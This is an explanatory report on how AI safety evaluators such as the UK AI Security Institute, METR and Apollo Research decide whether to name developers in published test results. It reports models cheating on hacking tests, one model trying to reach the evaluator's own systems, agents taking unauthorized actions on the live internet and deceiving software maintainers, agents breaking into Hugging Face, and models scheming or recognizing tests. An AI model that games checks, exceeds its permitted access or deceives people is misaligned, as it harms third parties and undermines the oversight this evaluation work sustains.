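# Naming or anonymizing AI developers in published safety test results

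## Who tests AI models and how results are attributed

A safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI model could cause or help a person cause. The company that builds a model, called its developer, runs many of these tests itself, and outside organizations, called evaluators, run others. Evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, California; commercial firms; and occasionally rival developers. An evaluator that publishes its results must decide whether to name the model's developer.

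In the spring of 2024, whether published results named AI developers seemed to depend on the kind of organization doing the testing. The UK institute left developers' names out of its first published results, while METR named the models it tested. This contrast weakened later that year, when the UK institute and its American counterpart jointly published evaluations that named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By 2026, the UK institute was also naming models in its own results, and METR was letting companies anonymize some of the information it gathered inside them.

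### What the tests measure

*Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of the UK institute's work, describes three testing methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat test the model in depth. In uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, novices or students attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI, and researchers measure whether it helps them.

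Evaluators use these methods to look for dangerous capabilities, which are knowledge or skills that could help someone carry out a serious attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models with people holding doctorates or similar qualifications, using more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. The experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology average in early 2024 and the chemistry average later that year.

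A capable model may still not give an attacker harmful help if its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that prevent such help, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Evaluators test safeguards by trying to break them, and one measure of their strength is how long an expert takes to do so. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other on questions of biological misuse. But in every system they tried, AISI's testers eventually found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

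Evaluators also look for unwanted behavior, which can occur without an attacker. This is behavior that users did not ask for, such as cheating on a task or flattering them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

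Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK AI Safety Institute never endorses a model as safe. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in May 2024 that developers can game safety tests, for instance by training a model on the test questions. It also argued that a model's score shows too little about the safety of products people build on the model. These limits matter for attribution because a reader who sees a company's name beside a score may take the score for a verdict on the company.

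### How an evaluator reaches a model

The simplest route is public access, where the evaluator uses the model as a customer would, through a website or a paid programming interface, and needs no special agreement. AISI took this route for the first results it published. Its *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models. The drawback is that testing begins only after the model is already available to the public.

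Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and test the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy or watch the tests. AISI found that two such open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly level in hacking ability with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Pre-release access is permission from a developer to test a model before the public can use it. Of the three routes, it is the only one that requires the developer's consent and the only one that lets an evaluator raise an alarm before release. Governments obtain it by agreement. Under agreements made in May 2026, the US government can test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before and after release (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Two years earlier,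 the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to Britain's voluntary arrangements because the UK's AI Safety Institute could see a model only if the company agreed.

A developer's consent may come with an approval right, a contractual power to approve or block what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which included the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public. The top tier has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and access close to an employee's.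 METR was in this tier, with six staff working on Anthropic's hardware.

METR evaluates AI models both with and without the developer's involvement. Its website lists fifteen model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and every one names the model. Twelve are labeled "Partnership", all of them for models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, labeled "No company involvement", cover models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and, in one entry, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. METR takes no payment for the work, but it accepts access and free usage from companies.

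### Who reads a result

A result has three possible audiences: the developer, governments and the public. They need different things from it.

The developer needs detailed results because it is the one that can repair a weak safeguard. It already knows which model the evaluator tested, so anonymity hides nothing from it. Governments want to know what to expect from AI and whether to intervene. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI sharing findings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. AISI can name developers in those channels even if its published reports do not. The public, including customers, journalists and independent researchers, has only the published text, as do other developers unless an evaluator briefs them privately.

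For its first two years, the UK institute (AISI) shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in its summary of the trends report. When an evaluator removes a developer's name from published results, it is therefore withholding the name mostly from the public.

### Five degrees of attribution

Between printing everything and printing nothing, evaluators have several options.

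- Named: the evaluator states the model and its developer. AISI did so in 2026 when it published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- Named with redactions: the evaluator states the name, but the text omits some of the evidence, usually at the developer's request. METR's November 2026 report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic is an example.
- Coded: the evaluator reports on each model separately under a label. AISI (2024) called the five models in its first published results Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.
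- Aggregated: the evaluator combines models, or shows only the best score at each date, without labels. Many of the charts in the AISI trends report plot a single line for the best performance so far.
- Unpublished: the result goes to the developer or a government and no further. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material.

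Coded and aggregated results are both anonymized, but coded results show how individual models differ. The 2024 color codes showed that two of the five models completed short software tasks on their own while the others did not, a difference that an aggregated result would have hidden. Coding also invites re-identification, which means working out which model a label stands for. Outsiders had little information to help them do this at the time. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the models' names were not known, nor was it known whether the institute had the latest versions.

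One report can combine several degrees of anonymity. The UK trends report mostly gives aggregated results, but its comparison of safeguards covers two individual models, one of them labeled "Model B". METR named Anthropic in its November 2026 report but called the company's unreleased systems Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had supplied these codenames, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains, and METR understood that the company used different ones internally.

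That report also shows that naming a developer does not guarantee that readers can see the evidence. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic redacted the material because it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

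Some redactions are less serious. An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least tell readers how much the redactions matter. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and discussed the redactions in the public one.

### The central trade-off

Naming the developer lets readers act on a test result. A hospital choosing between two models can avoid the one with weak safeguards, a legislator can question the company responsible, and a researcher can repeat the test. None of them can do this if the report uses a pseudonym such as "Purple". But a developer that expects to be named may refuse testing, or agree only if it controls what is published, and the public may then learn less than it would have from an anonymized result.

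For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR set out to judge whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. They had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. As concessions, however, METR let companies redact or anonymize their own non-public information and let any of them leave without announcement before approving that information for release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

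METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced a similar choice when they investigated the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

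This is good evidence that dependence on access changes what evaluators publish, but weaker evidence that developers fear being named. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications in early October 2026. Those people said the companies were worried about losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A company worried about trade secrets may accept being named but object to publishing the technical details behind a result, which is roughly what happened with METR's November report. The two motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because the information a company considers secret can be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk.

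The trade-off also applies to tests that don't need a developer's consent. The models in AISI's April 2024 exercise were already public, but the institute still used code names for them. An evaluator that hopes for early access to a developer's next model has a reason to be careful about how it presents the last one, although AISI attributes developers' continued cooperation to the rigor of its tests.

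Government institutes and nonprofits have become more alike in how they attribute results since the spring of 2024. AISI now names some models, including GPT-5.5, whose developer has worked with the institute. METR still names the companies it examines, but in its early 2026 report it tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. AISI took much the same approach in its trends report a few months earlier, writing that its purpose was to show broad trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

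## From color codes to named models at the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2024, three months before it released its first test results, AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It gave no rule on naming the companies whose models it tested.

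In practice, the institute was already leaving out developers' names. In the same document, it described demonstrations it had given at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In one, researchers told a language model about a teenager interested in French and history and asked it to recommend a career. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager had affluent parents and 13% when the parents were less affluent. AISI didn't say whose model this was, although it named outside groups that had worked on other demonstrations, including METR.

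### Five colors in May 2024

The five color-coded models in the May 2024 results came from major developers. AISI noted in parentheses that it had anonymized them but gave no reason. Each model kept the same color across tests, so readers could follow its results.

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden string of text. AISI used 83 public challenges meant for high-school students and 12 meant for university students. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set but made little progress on the university set. Because these challenges could have been in the models' training data, AISI also wrote ten of its own, and the models did about as well on those.

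AISI asked the models more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. It compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models performed about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker. Purple did better than the experts on advanced biology questions that required new ideas.

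AISI tested only Purple, Blue and Green on agent tasks, which a model must work through step by step without human help. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and Green completed fewer than 10%. Purple and Blue completed none of the longer tasks, some of which would take an expert up to 20 hours.

The safeguard results covered every model except Yellow. When testers asked harmful questions directly, most models rarely complied, but Green complied with up to 28% of the questions in a private set. With basic jailbreaks, all the models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

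The results show that Green was slightly worse than experts at science, the weakest of three models at software tasks, and the most likely of four to answer a harmful question from a user who had not tried to get around its safeguards. But readers could not learn who made Green, which version AISI had tested, or whether another of the colors came from the same company. Outsiders also could not check a year later whether the developer had strengthened the model's refusals. AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, so Green's developer presumably knew about the 28%, but its customers did not.

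### Named reports before release

Six months later, on November 19, 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the model's name in the headline. They published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on December 18. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share access to them, and they carried out both evaluations before the developers deployed the models.

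AISI had therefore used code names for models it could test without anyone's permission, and real names for models it could test early only because the developers gave it access. In at least these two cases, the developers evidently did not make anonymity a condition of early access. The number of models in each report may explain the difference better than the type of access. A report on one new model is hard to anonymize because few companies grant early access, so outsiders could probably guess whose model it was. The American institute may also have had a say in the decision to name the models.

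For most of the following year, no title or summary in AISI's list of blog posts named a model it had tested, though the posts may have named some in their text. The next clear case of naming came on November 26, 2025, when AISI published tests of three Claude models for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intend. One of the three was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

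### More than 30 systems without labels

Three weeks after naming the three Claude models, AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems and covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. "We do not label specific models or companies," AISI wrote in an appendix, explaining that the report focused on broad trends.

That reason works well for most of the capability results. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 the best models completed half. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Readers can learn from these figures how fast AI is advancing without knowing which company set each record.

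It works less well for safeguards, where AISI did compare individual systems. In one test of two systems' defenses against biological misuse, an expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new kind of attack.

AISI presented this as an example of progress but did not say whether the same company made both systems. If so, that company greatly improved its defenses in half a year. If not, the comparison may show only that one company had always taken more care than the other. The second explanation is a real possibility, because AISI found in the same report that experts needed very different amounts of time to break two recent models' defenses against biological misuse.

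AISI thought such differences usually depended on how much effort and money a company had put into its defenses, and which of its systems it had chosen to protect most heavily. That is a judgment about companies, even with the names removed. AISI did name companies when it described what had helped, writing that progress had followed the adoption of methods such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a training technique, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor a model's conversations in real time. It did not identify the companies whose systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

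There was also a practical reason to leave out model names, though AISI did not cite it. Developers had sometimes given the institute pre-release versions of models, or versions with different safeguards from the public ones. A customer who saw a familiar product name beside a score might wrongly assume that the score described the product on sale. An evaluator can address this by stating which version it tested, as AISI did the following year.

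The UK government published a factsheet on the same day. It listed greater transparency among the government's reasons for publishing the report, but did not discuss the missing names.

### Named comparisons in 2026

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI charted this result alongside those of other named models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo onward. Four months earlier, it had charted hacking scores at the same four difficulty levels without naming the models.

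AISI also stated how it had tested each group of models. On the easier tasks, it averaged 10 runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and 5 runs for models from GPT-5 onward. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on these tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. These limits matter because a larger allowance can raise a model's score. AISI's disclosure shows that an evaluator can name models tested under uneven conditions, provided it tells readers what the conditions were.

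OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI concluded from this that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know that the two models came from different companies, which code names like Purple and Blue would have hidden.

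In May, AISI named the same two models in an analysis of how fast hacking abilities were improving, a subject it had covered in December without naming models. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both models were well above the earlier trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also become the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

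In July, AISI compared developers directly. Its study of open-weight models named the closed models it compared them with. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrower tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI and CAISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models.

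AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, covered behavior that was more embarrassing for developers. An automated monitor reviewed records of hacking tests and flagged any in which a model broke the rules or went outside the task to get the answer. AISI called this cheating, but did not mean that the models necessarily intended to deceive anyone. Every model cheated in some of its runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the following rates.

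| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, the sort of comparison AISI had avoided in December. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thought the behavior depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. Because the models are named, readers can see that the rates do differ by developer. But readers can't use the rates to rank the models precisely. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treated the rates as minimums. If the 475 runs were independent, chance alone could also shift GPT-5.4's rate by about three percentage points in either direction,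 enough to change its place among the OpenAI models.

AISI did not name the model in the study's starkest case. AISI had misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI did not explain why it left out the name, or say whether the model was one of the five in the table. It may have thought it unfair to name a developer when its own mistake had helped cause the behavior, although two weeks later it named two developers after an incident in which its mistakes had again played a part.

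### The August 2026 incident report

In early August 2026, AISI disclosed that models it was testing had taken actions on the live internet against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

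AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported how many times it ran each model, which makes the comparison fairer. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five.

Even so, the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Some agents also found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI tested the models in configurations that were not commercially available. It acknowledged that its own choices partly enabled the behavior, and that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve as intended.

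AISI did not name the other five models in its post. They took none of the 19 actions in the remaining 44 runs, so omitting their names denied their developers some credit. That credit would have been modest, because the models averaged only about nine runs each and some might have avoided such actions by luck. Readers also could not check whether, for instance, an older Claude model had attempted the same challenge without incident.

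AISI's technical report on the incident names Mythos 5 as the model responsible, but AISI was more careful with the identities of bystanders. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced a diagram from the report in which a member of the public who had warned that the code was harmful appears as "PERSON_C". The model's fake accounts also have codes.

AISI wrote that it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it, but this doesn't explain why it named the developers. It would have been difficult to keep OpenAI's name out for long, because the company published its own account on August 4. OpenAI (2026) wrote that AISI had informed it of the incident the day before. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed the remaining actions to models from "another lab", but it also linked to AISI's post, which names the developers. Anthropic has acknowledged that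 the incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and said it planned to assess the records for signs of misalignment.

AISI continued to name models in the autumn. On September 28, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. On October 23, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the July incident.

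### A change of policy or a difference between reports

AISI may have changed its policy over time, or it may name models in reports about a single model and omit names from reports about trends.

AISI used color codes in May 2024, then named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A year later, it declined to label any model in the trends report, which it published only three weeks after naming three Claude models. By the summer of 2026, it was naming most of the models it wrote about. A single switch from codes to names can't explain this sequence.

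Up to the end of 2025, the kind of report better explains whether AISI named models. AISI anonymized the models in the May 2024 exercise and the trends report, which both covered several developers, and named them in reports that covered only one, such as the o1 evaluation. But this pattern did not hold in 2026, when AISI named models in other kinds of report too. The charts in the Mythos Preview evaluation included named OpenAI models, the May analysis was about a trend, and the cheating study compared two developers directly.

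The most likely account combines the two explanations. Until the end of 2025, AISI named models when it wrote about one developer and anonymized them when it wrote about several. By April 2026 it had begun to name models in comparisons too. This doesn't explain why AISI left one model unnamed in the cheating study and five in the incident post. Since all of these named comparisons come from hacking tests, they also don't show that AISI would now identify the two systems in its comparison of safeguards against biological misuse. AISI plans to publish the trends report regularly, so the next edition should show whether the change extends to safeguard comparisons.

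AISI has said little about its naming choices. The only direct reason it gave for leaving out names in any of these publications was the purpose of the trends report. Its February 2024 restriction on proprietary and sensitive information could have covered a developer's name, but AISI did not cite that restriction when it introduced the color codes. AISI plausibly wanted to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it access, but this is an inference.

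The reason for the change in 2026 must also be inferred, but events that spring offer a clue. AISI wrote in July that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and that this had prompted international warnings to act. People who defend computer systems need to know which models have these abilities and who can use them. They could have learned from an unlabeled chart that the danger was growing, but not which models to prepare for.

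## How nonprofits and other government institutes attribute results

METR has named models since its first evaluation, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, and CAISI, the US government's institute, also name models, under their own terms with developers. But a report that names a model can still leave out evidence, and the developer may have had to approve the text, depending on its agreement with the evaluator.

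### What METR's labels show

METR's labels "Partnership" and "No company involvement" show whether a developer took part in an evaluation, but not how much control it had. On its home page, METR also marks seven reviews and investigations as partnerships. OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, while no company had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, yet both are labeled "Partnership". Readers must look in each report for an explanation of how much control the developer had.

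METR refuses payment by choice. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results.

METR accepts free model usage from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing a developer's goodwill could therefore affect more than METR's tests of that developer's models. Donations can replace some of this support, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

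### OpenAI's approval right

OpenAI's 2025 post includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one contract, an evaluator may publish its work for noncommercial research or education with OpenAI's prior written approval. The evaluator also can't disclose confidential information without permission. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and anything the evaluator produced by using that model.

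The contract defines unreleased models to include individual versions and snapshots. Evaluators often test versions that the public never gets, such as one without the usual safeguards, so they might not be free to publish what they learned from those versions even after the developer releases the finished product.

In a separate extract on confidentiality, OpenAI lists the agreement's terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause couldn't freely publish its contract to show readers how independent it was. But OpenAI described the extracts as illustrative, so they may not match what any particular evaluator signed.

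OpenAI listed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 among those that evaluators had published after its review, and wrote that it reviews and approves such publications. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with the company. Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

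METR and OpenAI have described the purpose of these reviews differently. OpenAI wrote that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same day as OpenAI's post, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and wasn't approving conclusions about safety. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a developer that disagrees with a conclusion may call it inaccurate.

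The Codex-Max report also shows that an evaluation that names the developer can depend on evidence readers can't see. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put this at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that it would probably stay below 20 hours with further development.

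METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that it had relied on, but it hadn't independently verified them. It explained the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit only by saying that OpenAI had shared confidential information. Readers therefore know whose model METR tested and what METR concluded, but they can't check those assumptions.

An approval right doesn't always keep embarrassing results out of print. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable because the model cheated so often.

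METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

That warning is more informative than the absence of any known veto, because the public might never have learned of a conclusion that OpenAI blocked. An evaluator may also write more cautiously when it knows that a developer's lawyers will read the draft, even if they request few changes. METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI used its power lightly in these cases, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

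Evaluators can also publicly disagree with developers that cooperate with them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it review the argument. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR published its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed.

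### Code names inside METR

METR names developers in its reports but hides their names from most of its own staff during testing. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with, what an unreleased model can do, or when the evaluation will take place.

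METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the code name even when talking to someone who knows which model it is, and normally refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only people working on the evaluation can see the model's answers. These rules are meant to prevent leaks, including accidental ones. METR's policy warns staff about revealing names in calendar entries, which may appear on the screens outside meeting rooms.

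AISI's color codes in 2024 hid the models' identities from the public, but presumably not from the institute's testers. METR instead uses animal names to protect developers until publication, when it usually replaces them with the real names. An evaluator can therefore promise a developer secrecy during testing without promising anonymity afterward.

The policy also bars staff from confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because a series of such denials would reveal which models it did have. A model's absence from METR's public list is therefore poor evidence that METR hasn't tested it, since the results may be unpublished.

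METR also restricts what staff say about developers. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a particular kind of task, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a certain level of ability. METR worries that listeners could treat such claims as hints about unreleased models, so staff must base their comments on public information and say so.

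### One public report on four companies

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR planned in late 2025 to assess each company's overall risk of losing control of its AI, instead of evaluating one model at a time, and then combine the assessments into a public report on the industry. METR wanted to know whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk, a question it could answer without ranking the companies.

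METR carried out the first such exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to a note on the website of Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR prepared a private report for each company and one public report of more than 300 pages on its findings across all four.

Each company could therefore read a detailed assessment of its own weaknesses, while the public learned about the industry and which companies had taken part. But METR let companies anonymize their non-public information, so readers could know that METR had examined Google, for example, without knowing whether a particular piece of evidence came from Google.

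METR's evidence came from its own tests, public documents, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. Companies may be more willing to share such incidents if they can remain anonymous, particularly when their competitors' incidents will appear in the same report. This may explain why METR accepted anonymity here even though it kept control of the final text.

METR's home page lists Amazon as a fifth company with which it has piloted risk assessments. METR doesn't say which pilot Amazon took part in, and it carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, so the listing doesn't show that Amazon joined the first one and used its right to leave without an announcement.

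### Control over what evaluators can examine

Even if a developer can't approve a report, it may decide what evidence the evaluator sees. After METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation, provided data on only one week of the operation, and limited other access.

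METR was fairly open about the limits of its investigation at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the start of METR's account, where METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on July 7 to 13.

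METR's statement and the newspaper's report could both be accurate. An investigator can publish nearly everything important it finds in one week of records and still miss what happened in another week. A redaction usually leaves a visible gap in the text, but readers may not notice missing records unless the investigator states which ones it had. Naming OpenAI did help, because the senator could direct questions to the right company.

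### Apollo Research's terms

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists 16 tests between August 2024 and July 2026 and names the developer and model in every entry. Twelve entries cover OpenAI models, three cover Anthropic models and one covers a Meta model. Some entries cover two models.

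These tests appear under the heading "System cards", the name for safety documents that developers publish about their models. Developers therefore announce much of Apollo's work in documents they control. Because a system card already identifies the model, Apollo has little reason to hide the developer's name.

Apollo has also named developers when its findings were concerning. It found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It also found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being tested. Apollo disclosed that it had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's customers could learn that an outside group had been unwilling to reach a conclusion about the model.

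Apollo often specifies that it tested an early or near-final version, which helps readers avoid confusing that version with the product on sale.

OpenAI reviewed Apollo's report on o1 and METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. The terms for Anthropic's and Meta's models are less clear because Apollo's list doesn't include them. The named results show that Anthropic and Meta tolerated publication, but not whether they had a contractual right to prevent it.

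Apollo also publishes its own accounts of some tests, which lets it correct what appears in a system card. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card included Apollo's finding that the model seemed to behave better when it recognized a test. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports a new analysis of 3,110 samples, in which Apollo found that differences between the test scenarios explained the pattern. Apollo no longer considered the pattern clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it recognized a test.

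In the same post, Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for one coding scenario, which reduced GPT-5's rate there from 57% to 2.1%. Across 24 scenarios, it found covert actions in 2.46% of GPT-5's runs, compared with 5.12% for OpenAI's older o3. Because the post named the model, readers of the system card could tell which results Apollo had revised. They could also see that a version of GPT-5 trained to comply with all requests had a higher rate of covert actions (28.36%) than the normal version.

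Apollo Research's public list of its work may be incomplete. In a summary of its history, Apollo states that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, but its list for that year includes only OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo may have defined major labs narrowly, published other work elsewhere, or given some developers results that never became public. In the last case, the list would show how Apollo attributes published results but not how often developers let it publish.

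Apollo differs from METR on payment and legal form. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It also planned to sell AI safety products.

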